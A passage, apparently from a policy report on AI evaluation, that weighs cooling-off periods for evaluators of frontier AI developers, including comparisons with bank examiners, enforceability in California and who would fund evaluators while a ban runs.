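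A cooling-off period can protect secrets by stopping evaluators from joining rivals of the developer they have just assessed. It can also protect evaluators' independence by stopping them from joining that developer, since they then have less reason to please it as a future employer. US law on bank examiners is meant to protect independence. For a year after leaving government, a senior examiner may not work for a bank they examined, but may join a competing bank.

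OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include "cool off periods" and disclosures of conflicts of interest. An arrangement meant to protect training methods would also have to cover rival developers.

In the example above, a one-year ban on joining rivals would remove the evaluators' share of the risk for the first year. Evaluators who left early in that year would start joining rivals in the second year, when replay might already be common knowledge.

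The ban on working for any frontier developer would cut evaluators off from many of the best-paid jobs in the field, so a nonprofit might struggle to recruit them. In California, the ban might also be unenforceable if it appeared only in a contract.

Somebody would also have to pay evaluators while they waited out the ban. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, so payments from the developer could undermine their independence. A government or an industry-wide fund could pay instead. The cost would be much lower if the ban applied only to the few evaluators who had seen the full recipe.
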